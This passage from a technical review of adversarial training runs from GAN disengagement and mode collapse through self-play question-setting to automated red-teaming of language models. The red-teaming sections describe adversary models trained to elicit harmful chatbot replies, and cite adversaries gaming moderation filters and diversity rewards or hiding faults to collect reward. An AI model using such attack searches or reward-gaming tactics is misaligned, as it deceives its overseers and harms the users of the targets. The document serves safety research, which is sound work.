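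Disengagement is worse than an ordinary gap in strength because the losing side no longer gets the feedback it needs to catch up. This lack of feedback probably stopped the new adversaries that Timbers and colleagues trained against their chess agent.

### A discriminator that is nearly always right

In a GAN, the generator learns from the discriminator's verdicts. The discriminator gives each picture a raw score, *a*, and converts it into an estimated probability that the picture is real, D = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)). The generator in the original GAN tries to lower log(1 − D) for the pictures it makes. In a common alternative, it tries to lower −log D. Both losses push D upwards, but the strength of the push depends on their slopes with respect to the raw score:

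slope of log(1 − D) = −D

slope of −log D = −(1 − D).

| Probability the discriminator gives a fake | Push under the original loss | Push under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The original loss therefore gives the generator the weakest training signal when it is furthest behind. The alternative loss still provides a signal to raise the discriminator's score, but this helps little unless the generator can also tell which changes to the picture would raise it. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that information about which changes would help deteriorates as the discriminator approaches perfection.

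They argue that a generator's pictures occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures, because the generator makes each one from a list of random numbers much shorter than the picture's list of pixels. Real photographs probably occupy a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never overlap over a sizeable area, much as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points. Some discriminator can therefore separate real from fake without error, and its output is flat around almost every picture. Slightly changing a fake doesn't change that output, so the output gives no information about how to improve the generator.

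Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if a discriminator's outputs and slopes are within ε of those of a perfect discriminator, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than *M*ε/(1 − ε), where *M* reflects how sensitive the pictures are to the generator's parameters. To measure the effect, they also froze a generator at several stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in under 50 steps, even when the pictures were already good. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude.

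Under the alternative loss, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged. Following them made the pictures worse. Arjovsky and Bottou explain this with a proof that random errors in a near-perfect discriminator can give the generator's updates infinite variance, though they concede that the proof assumes those errors are more independent than is realistic.

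### A strong discriminator that still gives useful feedback

In *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, Li, Madry and colleagues (2018) found evidence for keeping the adversary strong in a simpler setting, although the results above might suggest keeping it weak. Their real data come from two overlapping bell curves on a number line, and the generator has to find the centres of both. The discriminator chooses up to two intervals where real data seem more common than fakes.

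Li and colleagues prove that if the discriminator chooses the best possible intervals at every step, the generator ends up close to the real data from almost any reasonable starting point. They also simulated a discriminator that moves its intervals by gradient steps, as real GANs do. They started the generator from a grid of positions and ran each start 120 times with random intervals. The optimal discriminator succeeded everywhere except where the generator's two centres began at the same point. The gradient-trained discriminator often failed, and letting the generator look five discriminator steps ahead helped only partly.

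One cause of failure was what Li and colleagues call discriminator collapse, in which a weak discriminator gets weaker. If one of the discriminator's intervals lies where fakes outnumber real data, the gradient shrinks it. Once its width reaches zero, it cannot grow back and no longer contributes to the generator's learning.

The two papers are compatible because the best discriminator is perfect in one and not in the other. Bell curves overlap everywhere, so even the best intervals misclassify many samples, and the discriminator's advantage shrinks gradually as the generator improves. Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy creates a similar overlap by adding random noise to both real and generated pictures before they reach the discriminator. An adversary's strength is therefore harmless as long as small improvements by its opponent still change the result.

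### When every attempt gets the same score

Language models usually learn from scored attempts instead of from gradients passed through an opponent. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt counts for or against a behaviour according to its

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

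If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal about the task. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts in a group get the same reward is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chances for a group of 16 are as follows.

| Success rate | Chance that all 16 attempts score the same |
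|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.003% |

With 16 attempts per group, an adversary that succeeds 1% of the time has no successes in 85% of its groups, so those groups provide no training signal. Larger groups help, but a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of containing a success. When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its reward is almost four standard deviations above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. An adversary at 1% can therefore still learn, but slowly, and useful groups become rarer as its success rate falls.

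The target has the same problem, since a 99% success rate produces as many uniform groups as a 1% rate. But a target that withstands 99% of attacks needs to improve much less than its adversary does. The side that gets ahead early may therefore stay ahead. Researchers at Microsoft found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained.

Developers can make ties rarer by having a judge grade each attempt on a scale instead of marking it as a success or failure. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so if 16 failed attacks get almost identical grades, it magnifies the small differences between them, including those that are only noise in the judge's grading.

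### Parasites that do better by winning less

Programs that evolve against each other disengage for a similar reason. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all members within each population are equally likely to reproduce. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), tried to prevent this by reducing the stronger side's reward for winning every contest. They call the two sides hosts and parasites, by analogy with diseases that spread better if they do not kill their hosts too quickly.

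Each population consisted of 25 strings of 100 binary digits, all starting at 0. Every string met five random opponents, and the one with more 1s won. Strings that won more often were more likely to reproduce. Cartlidge and Bullock tilted the contest by making a mutated digit turn into a 1 three times out of four in parasites, but only half the time in hosts. They then scored each parasite by

fitness = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²,

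where *x* is its number of wins as a fraction of the best parasite's, and λ sets the fraction that earns the highest fitness. At λ = 1, the parasite that wins most has the highest fitness. At λ = 0.75, the ideal parasite wins three quarters as often as the best one, whose own fitness falls from 1 to 0.89. At λ = 0.5, the best parasite's fitness is zero.

In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations. Both populations drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone produces (about 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts). Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random seed but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both evolved further than either would have alone.

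As λ fell and the parasites were held back more, the populations tended to stay engaged but stagnate below the best possible level, because selection was too weak. But if every parasite wins every contest, they all have *x* = 1 and the same fitness, whatever the value of λ. Reduced virulence can therefore help prevent disengagement, but it cannot reverse it once it is complete.

Variety among the parasites does not solve the problem by itself. In a second game, Cartlidge and Bullock compared reduced virulence with a rule that gives more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. That rule kept the populations varied but left them prone to settling into a mediocre stable state. Populations under reduced virulence were less prone to this. Both games are far simpler than language-model training. A stalled language model also does not mutate at random, so it is less likely to lose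 skills the way these strings did.

### Rewarding tasks that a second agent can solve

An adversary that designs tasks has an easy way to win every time, which is to make them impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, remove this incentive by adding a second agent that attempts the same tasks as the target. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the adversary for regret:

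regret = second agent's reward − target's reward.

The second agent also trains to raise the regret, while the target trains to lower it. With invented rewards for four mazes, the rule works like this:

| Maze | Target's reward | Second agent's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too hard for the target | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
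| Much too hard for the target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the target cannot yet solve. As the target improves, that maze gets harder. Dennis and colleagues prove that the target has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best response, but they do not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

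Targets trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained against a plain adversary, which only minimises the target's reward, or on random mazes. In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED's targets reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against the plain adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED's targets succeeded 18% of the time and the others never did.

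A second experiment shows disengagement directly. The target had to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot while the adversary applied forces to its joints. Dennis and colleagues first capped those forces at a tenth of the target's strength, then raised the cap over 300 rounds until it matched the target's full strength. Once the cap reached that level, the plain adversary drove the target's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also made the task harder, but left it solvable.

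A chatbot's adversary has fewer chances to set impossible tasks, because the target can nearly always refuse. The problem returns when the target must also complete a task, since the adversary could then win by making the task impossible. Testing a second model on the same task would reveal this if it failed too.

### Questions that the solver gets right half the time

Rewarding the adversary for a particular success rate is simpler, because it needs no second agent. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, apply this to mathematics. They make two copies of a language model and train one to set questions and the other to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer serves as the answer key. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with it, the question-setter earns

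reward = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question earns the full reward at 50% agreement and nothing at 100%. The choice of 50% has a rationale in the group arithmetic, because right and wrong answers are then most evenly mixed. The solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

Huang and colleagues alternated between training the two models for four rounds, with solvers of three sizes. Their average scores on mathematics benchmarks were:

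| Solver's size (parameters) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | **27.39** | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | **39.20** | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | **49.07** | 46.52 |

All three models finished well above where they started, but they made most of their gains in the first round and eventually declined. The larger models peaked later. In a separate comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model that played both roles peaked at 47.31 in the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model that sets its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers, which may also be a concern for adversarial self-play with a single model.

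The 4-billion-parameter solvers were also tested on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, using GPT-4o's answers as the key. The results resemble a checkpoint matrix, except that the numbers show how often the target succeeds.

| | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1 solver** | 59.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| **Round 2 solver** | 57.0% | 51.5% | 45.0% |
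| **Round 3 solver** | 61.0% | 53.5% | 50.5% |

The first solver's accuracy falls by 12 points across its row, which shows that the question-setter kept producing harder questions. The columns show that the solver barely improved after the first round, and the differences are small for samples of 200.

The answer key also became less accurate. When checked with GPT-4o, the majority answer was right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third. But bad labels do not fully explain the decline in performance. With Google's Gemini as the checker, the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated data may also have made the models less varied or amplified their biases.

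### Why these loops stall

*R-Diverse* (2026) found that R-Zero typically stops improving or declines after three rounds. It attributes this to repetition that the similarity penalty misses, because questions can differ in wording while testing the same reasoning. Its own method, designed to correct this, kept improving for five rounds, so co-training does not have to stall that early. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, also found that smaller models often stop improving within a few rounds.

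*DARC* (2026) models the solver's ability and a question's difficulty as points on the same scale. If ability exceeds difficulty by *g*, the solver succeeds with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). The ideal question has *g* = 0, but the difficulty this requires changes whenever the solver learns, so the question-setter has to keep adjusting. The formula also implies that disengagement can return even when the question-setter aims for a 50% success rate. The slope of the reward with respect to difficulty has size *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to 0.25 near the ideal difficulty and only 0.007 when the solver is five units ahead. A question-setter that far behind would get almost no guidance on how to catch up.

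The reward may also matter less than the quality of the data. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and data filtering on two tasks, including predicting what short programs print. Without the filter that controls which questions enter training, the solver collapsed irreversibly under every reward tested. Giving the question-setter access to verified answers even sped up the collapse if the solver's reward did not depend on those answers.

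In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them, with software tests as the check. The bug-planting role normally gets a higher reward for bugs that few repair attempts fix, but is penalized if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. With this reward, the model gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems. It performed almost the same when Wei and colleagues instead rewarded every valid bug equally. They think a success rate measured from eight attempts is too noisy for the model to learn much about what makes a bug hard.

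This seems to conflict with R-Zero, where training the question-setter raised the 4-billion-parameter solver's average from 45.0 to 49.9. But that comparison removed all of the question-setter's training, including the repetition penalty. In the bug experiment, the bug-planting role still learned to produce valid bugs, and it shared its parameters with a solver that kept improving. So the evidence for training the adversary is stronger than the evidence for any particular difficulty reward.

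Wei and colleagues also explain how a capable adversary could earn the full difficulty reward while teaching its target nothing. It could plant a fault that makes a program fail at random, at exactly the rate that earns the most reward, and hide it too well for the target to find. It could also stick to one kind of task, such as multiplication, and make the numbers longer whenever the target improves. They recommend basing the tasks on varied real material and stopping the adversary from drifting far from its original instructions.

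### What is lost when the adversary holds back

A question-setter only has to teach, but a safety adversary also has to find the target's worst failures. The table below shows what the rewards would be if developers applied the same rules to attacks. The row for reduced virulence assumes that the best adversary always wins.

| Reward rule | Attack never works | Works 50% of the time | Works 75% of the time | Always works |
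|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Reduced virulence, λ = 0.75 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.8 |
| Regret, if the second model resists the attack | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Regret, if the second model fails equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under R-Zero's rule, an attack that always works gets no more reward than one that never does. This makes sense for teaching, because a solver that gets every attempt wrong has no correct ones to compare them with. But in a safety test, an attack that always works is the most important thing to find, and this reward would train the adversary to stop using it. Regret gives such an attack the full reward only if the second model can resist it. Two models with similar training may share many weaknesses, and regret doesn't reward the adversary for finding those.

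Rewarding the adversary for holding back also makes its attack success rate less informative. If its reward is highest when half its attacks succeed, a steady 50% success rate shows that it is matching its attacks to the target's current ability, but not how often it could succeed at full strength. To measure that, developers would have to freeze the target and train an adversary against it with a reward that simply rises with the success rate.

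Developers could use a restrained adversary for training and an unrestrained one for testing. Some attacks might still work every time, and reinforcement learning would then have nothing to compare, because all of the target's attempts to resist would get the same score. For those attacks, developers could train the target on an example of a good response, or weaken the attack until the target sometimes resists it.

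## Does the adversary narrow to a few kinds of attack?

An adversary that narrows to a few kinds of attack resembles a GAN's generator in mode collapse. Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compares its language-model adversary and target to a GAN's generator and discriminator.

### A generator chasing eight clusters

The standard demonstration of mode collapse uses training data made of points on a plane, gathered in eight small clusters around a circle. The generator should learn to put an eighth of its points in each cluster. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary GAN on this task in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, and it never put a significant share of its points in more than one cluster at a time.

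The collapse starts because the discriminator scores one cluster as more real than the others. Against a fixed discriminator, the best possible generator puts every point at the single place with the highest score, and each ordinary update is a small step in that direction. Once the points have gathered in one cluster, the discriminator learns that points there are mostly fake and lowers its score for that place. Another cluster then has the highest score, so the generator collapses onto that one instead, and the cycle repeats.

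Metz and colleagues' remedy, called unrolling, makes the generator allow for the discriminator's reply. They compute the generator's loss against a copy of the discriminator that has taken *K* further training steps:

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_D^K(θ_G, θ_D)),

where θ_G and θ_D are the parameters of the two networks and θ_D^K is the discriminator after those steps. Because θ_D^K depends on what the generator does, the generator's gradient gains a term for how the discriminator would respond. Crowding into one cluster no longer pays, since the copy has already marked that cluster down. Simply training the real discriminator for *K* extra steps does not have this effect, because the generator would still treat the result as fixed. With ten steps of look-ahead, the generator soon spread its points over all eight clusters.

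A larger test used images of three handwritten digits, which can form 1,000 combinations. Metz and colleagues counted how many combinations each generator produced.

| Discriminator's size | No look-ahead | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the generator's | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Half of the generator's | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Look-ahead helped the generator cover more of the 1,000 combinations, but doubling the discriminator's size helped more, and GANs of ordinary size covered all of them without look-ahead. So a generator's narrowness can be partly due to a discriminator too weak to penalize it.

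Narrowing is also hard to see in the output. On small photographs, GANs with and without look-ahead made pictures of similar quality. Metz and colleagues also checked which of four models could best reproduce each of 1,280 training photographs. The model with ten steps of look-ahead came closest for 61% of them, while the model with no look-ahead came closest for under 1%. Dropping the rarer kinds of picture can improve average picture quality, because the generator can use all its capacity on the common kinds.

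### Why the points move together

The account so far does not explain why the generator's points stay in a crowd instead of spreading out when the discriminator catches up. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace this to the fact that one set of parameters produces every point, so an update that moves one point also moves the rest. They replaced the generator with a cloud of *N* points, each moving at a speed proportional to

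((g₁ − g₂)/*N*) × (slope of the discriminator's score at that point) + g₂ × (average slope over all points).

Here g₁ is how strongly a point responds to the slope at its own position, and g₂ is how strongly it responds to the slopes at the other points. When g₂ was 0, each point climbed its own slope, and the points spread out and settled on all eight clusters. The points stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely when g₂ was a fifth of g₁. Durr and colleagues used 2,000 points, so at that setting the average slope had 500 times the weight of a point's own slope.

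A cloud like this can split only when the average slope is close to zero, which happens when the discriminator's lowest score is at the centre of the cloud and the slopes on opposite sides cancel. If the lowest score is off-centre, the whole cloud moves in one direction. A discriminator that takes more training steps per generator step places its lowest score more precisely, and it needs more steps when the coupling between points is stronger. A penalty on steep slopes also prevented collapse, but only at medium strength. With a weak penalty the cloud kept jumping, and with a strong one it had not settled when training stopped.

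The model is heavily simplified, with a coupling that stays fixed during training. But a language-model adversary also writes all its attacks with one set of parameters, so reinforcing one attack probably makes similar attacks more likely. If the rest of the model carries over to language models, training the target more between the adversary's updates would help keep the adversary's attacks varied, but it would also increase the risk of disengagement.

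### Why one working attack is enough

An adversary trained only on its success rate gets the same reward for repeating one attack that always works as for using a hundred different ones that always work, so training gives it no incentive to vary its attacks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained models often collapse onto a few of many equally rewarding options, and compares this to mode collapse in GANs.

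An invented example shows how a tie turns into a monopoly. Suppose an adversary uses attack A in 30% of its attempts and attack B in 10%, and both always work. The other 60% of its attempts always fail. In the simplest form of policy-gradient learning, each option has a score that determines how often the adversary picks it, and

change in an option's score ∝ (its share of attempts) × (its reward − the average reward).

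The average reward is 0.4, so A's score rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A gains three times as fast as B only because the adversary already uses it three times as often. With small update steps, the adversary uses A eleven times as often as B by the time it succeeds 95% of the time, and B's share eventually shrinks towards zero.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model changes this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best strategy under such a penalty:

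final probability of an attack ∝ (its starting probability) × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Attacks with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, so A and B would end at three to one. But the formula magnifies any difference in reward. If B worked only 80% of the time, A's advantage over B would grow by a further factor of e^(0.2/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.1 and about 485 million for β = 0.01. The penalty also can't do much for an attack that the starting model almost never tries.

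How well the penalty works in practice depends on the starting model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested it on a small language model learning to solve problems with checkable answers. On one task, where the model's answers were varied from the start, a strong penalty kept them varied, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight tries. On another task, the model solved only 21% within eight tries with the same penalty, compared with 82% with a method that replays varied solutions found earlier in training.

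### Rewarding adversaries for novelty

Narrowing appeared in the first well-known attempt to train one language model to attack another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had an adversary write questions meant to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Without training, its questions succeeded 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, they succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, the adversary roughly matched paid human testers in both difficulty and variety. Perez and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a text shares with the others in its set.

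Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave their adversary a higher reward for prompts that differed from its earlier ones. They measured the difference with Self-BLEU and with the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This novelty reward produced both high success and high variety, which adjusting the drift penalty alone never did. Against chatbots, the novelty reward also raised the success rate, probably because effective prompts were hard to find and the reward made the adversary explore.

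They also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that had scored 0% on a standard toxicity test. But an automatic classifier judged the toxicity, and the examples in the paper are mostly polite, if odd, corrections of harmless questions, so some of the 196 are probably misclassified. Another weakness is that the embedding-based novelty reward stagnates as training goes on, as *DiveR-CT* (2024) found.

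*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) built variety into the search by keeping the best prompt found so far for each of 100 combinations of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. A language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt from one combination to fit another, and a judge model decided whether the new prompt should replace the existing one. A filter discarded rewrites that were too close to the original. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Without the filter, success rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other, increased from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused its best prompts for many combinations, so filling every combination doesn't guarantee that the attacks differ much.

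The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a model generate many different goals, then trained an adversary to pursue them. In the multi-step versions, the adversary made several attempts in a row and received a higher reward when an attempt differed from its earlier ones. To measure variety in style separately from variety in goals, Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each attack's embedding that reflected its goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

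| Adversary | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Assigned goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Assigned goals, multi-step | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Assigned goals, multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

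The success rates count any reply that a general moderation filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done what the assigned goal required, the multi-step adversaries succeeded only 3% of the time. The adversaries had learned to trigger the filter largely regardless of their goals, so the added variety was not quite the kind intended.

Adversaries can game the diversity reward too. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long attacks because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to look different. They also report that attacks from adversaries trained with the earlier novelty reward looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", although they scored four times as high for diversity as attacks from adversaries trained on success alone. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a diversity reward made one adversary's attacks more varied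 and more successful outside the area it had trained on, but slightly worse within it. The same reward made training collapse when it was added to the settings that had worked best without it.

### Counting strategies instead of words

Two attacks can use the same trick with almost no words in common, so several recent papers sort attacks by strategy. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o label their adversaries' attacks using a list of 35 tactics, then computed the entropy of the labels, which is higher when attacks are spread more evenly over more tactics. An adversary trained against a fixed target mostly used one tactic and scored 0.90, while the self-play adversary scored 2.20. If the entropy was computed with natural logarithms, these scores correspond to about two and a half and nine equally common tactics, respectively.

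The eight-cluster example would lead us to expect this. A fixed target never learns to resist the attack the adversary uses most, so training does not push the adversary to try others. *Active Attacks* (2025) retrains the target after each round so that the adversary has to look for weaknesses it has not yet exploited.

Training against a changing target does not guarantee varied attacks, though. Tava (2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*) sorted the successful attacks of co-trained adversaries into seven families by their similarity to short descriptions. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training, although their final share ranged from 32% to 79% across three runs. Tava did not compare these adversaries with ones trained against a fixed target, so co-trained adversaries may well narrow over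 time and still use more varied attacks than adversaries whose target never changes.

### Strength and coverage

A narrow adversary can still be a strong one. The narrowest adversary in Beutel and colleagues' comparison was the most successful, and the most varied one hardly ever succeeded. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many existing attack methods, found one that broke GPT-5.2 97.5% of the time with a diversity score of only 0.17, while a method with highly varied attacks succeeded 11% of the time. More variety does not always mean less success, however, since the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues sometimes improved both.

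Evaluators therefore need to report an adversary's strength (how often its attacks work) separately from its coverage (how many kinds of weakness it finds). *AutoPI* (2026) defines coverage as the share of known techniques with which an adversary has at least one success. By that measure, one success with a technique counts as much as fifty, so *ASPIRE* (2026) also computes the chance that two randomly chosen successes are of different kinds. Two hypothetical adversaries, each making 100 attempts, show why both figures matter.

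| | Narrow adversary | Broad adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 90 | 40 |
| Successes by kind of attack, out of ten kinds | 88, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Coverage | 30% | 40% |
| Average coverage in 40 of its successes | 19% | 40% |
| Chance that two successes differ in kind | 4% | 75% |

The two look similar on coverage alone, but much of the narrow adversary's coverage comes from having more successes, so *AutoPI* also compares adversaries on equal numbers of successes. Coverage also depends on the list of attack kinds. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) calls its own categories "design choices, not natural kinds" and warns that different ones would give different coverage figures. Coverage is therefore comparable only between adversaries scored on the same list, and no list includes techniques that nobody has thought of.

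Coverage can also be low because the target has only one weakness, in which case an adversary that uses only one attack has found everything there is to find. To check, developers can fix the weakness it found and let the adversary search again. *Auto-RT* (2025) measures diversity this way, as the success rate the adversary achieves after the target has acquired defences against the adversary's first round of strategies.

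Samvelyan and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama 2. They retrained the model on prompts from 12 of their grids, and the attack success rate on prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they repeated the search against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The held-out prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, so testing on them showed that the model had learned to resist those attacks, but not how many others remained.

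In co-training, the target makes such repairs continually, so an adversary that uses only one kind of attack at a time could still cover many over a run. This is useful only if the target keeps its earlier defences. The discriminator in the eight-cluster example lost them. Each time it lowered its scores for the generator's current cluster, the generator could again score better by moving to another, including one it had already visited.

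## Does it help to train against many opponents instead of one?

Training a model only against its latest opponent does not reward it for keeping a defence that this opponent never tests. The third target in the invented checkpoint cycle lost a defence this way. One remedy is to train against a population, a set of opponents that may include past versions, separately trained rivals or both.

### Keeping old opponents in training

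In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame" for programs that evolve against each other. It keeps the best individual of each generation and tests new individuals against a sample of these as well as against current opponents. A strategy that beats current opponents but can no longer beat earlier ones therefore gets a lower score. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) treat competitive evolution of this kind and self-play as two names for one method. Researchers who use self-play have a similar remedy.

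Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in physical contests. In one contest, two four-legged "ants" each tried to run past the other to a goal. When each ant trained only against the other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered, a failure called disengagement. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable, probably because the weaker ant met some opponents it could beat.

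Four agents then learned sumo wrestling by self-play, each with a different limit on how far back its opponents could come from. After training, the agents wrestled one another. The table gives each agent's average results (the remaining matches were draws).

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
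| Last fifth of training | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half of training | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All of training | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent won least often with both the humanoid and the ant body, but the best range of past opponents depended on the body. For the humanoid, including opponents from the start of training was almost as bad as using only the latest version. Old opponents are useful only if they are still hard to beat. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid cannot stand up, so it always loses within a few steps, while an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring.

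These contests measure overall strength rather than forgetting. An agent could have won more often because it remembered how to beat old opponents, or because its training was more stable.

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the games against past versions as a precaution against "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against varied opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat the version just before it.

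The system also learned which past versions were worth playing. Each one had a quality score *q*, and the chance of picking it was proportional to e^*q*. If the current agent lost to a past version, the score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell by

0.01 / (*N* × chance of picking that version),

where *N* is the number of past versions. Dividing by the chance of picking a version makes up for the fact that some versions play more often than others. On average, a version's score therefore falls by 0.01 × *w*/*N* for each game against the pool, where *w* is the current agent's win rate against it. In a pool of 100, after about 10,000 such games, a version that always loses is picked 37% as often as one that always wins. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others continue to drop, so it gradually returns to training.

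The scores also show how fast the agent is improving. When it improves quickly, only recent versions keep high scores. Later in training, OpenAI Five's opponents were much older versions of itself, which according to the paper suggests that progress had slowed.

Training against saved earlier versions of the opponent more clearly helps the target than the adversary, because the target has to resist every attack, old or new. The adversary only has to beat the current target, and training against old targets rewards it for attacks that no longer work. Old targets can still help an adversary that has fallen so far behind that all its attacks on the current target fail. Training against them also keeps old attacks in use, which matters if the target later loses the defence that stopped them.

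### Choosing which opponents to train against

OpenAI Five's 80/20 split is one of many possible mixes. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several older methods differ only in the mix they use. Their general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play every saved strategy of one side against every saved strategy of the other, and record the average results in a table.
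2. Use the table to decide how often each saved strategy should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new strategy by reinforcement learning to do as well as possible against that mix.
4. Save the new strategy and start again.

The second step is where the methods differ.

| Method | Opponents that a new strategy trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent that is still learning |
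| Iterated best response | The most recently saved strategy |
| Fictitious play (George Brown, 1951) | All saved strategies equally often |
| Double oracle (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) | A mix that is an equilibrium among the saved strategies |

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough that you can work through the double oracle method by hand. A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. At the start, the only saved move is rock.

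| Saved moves | Equilibrium among them | Best response in the full game | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None that wins | 0 |

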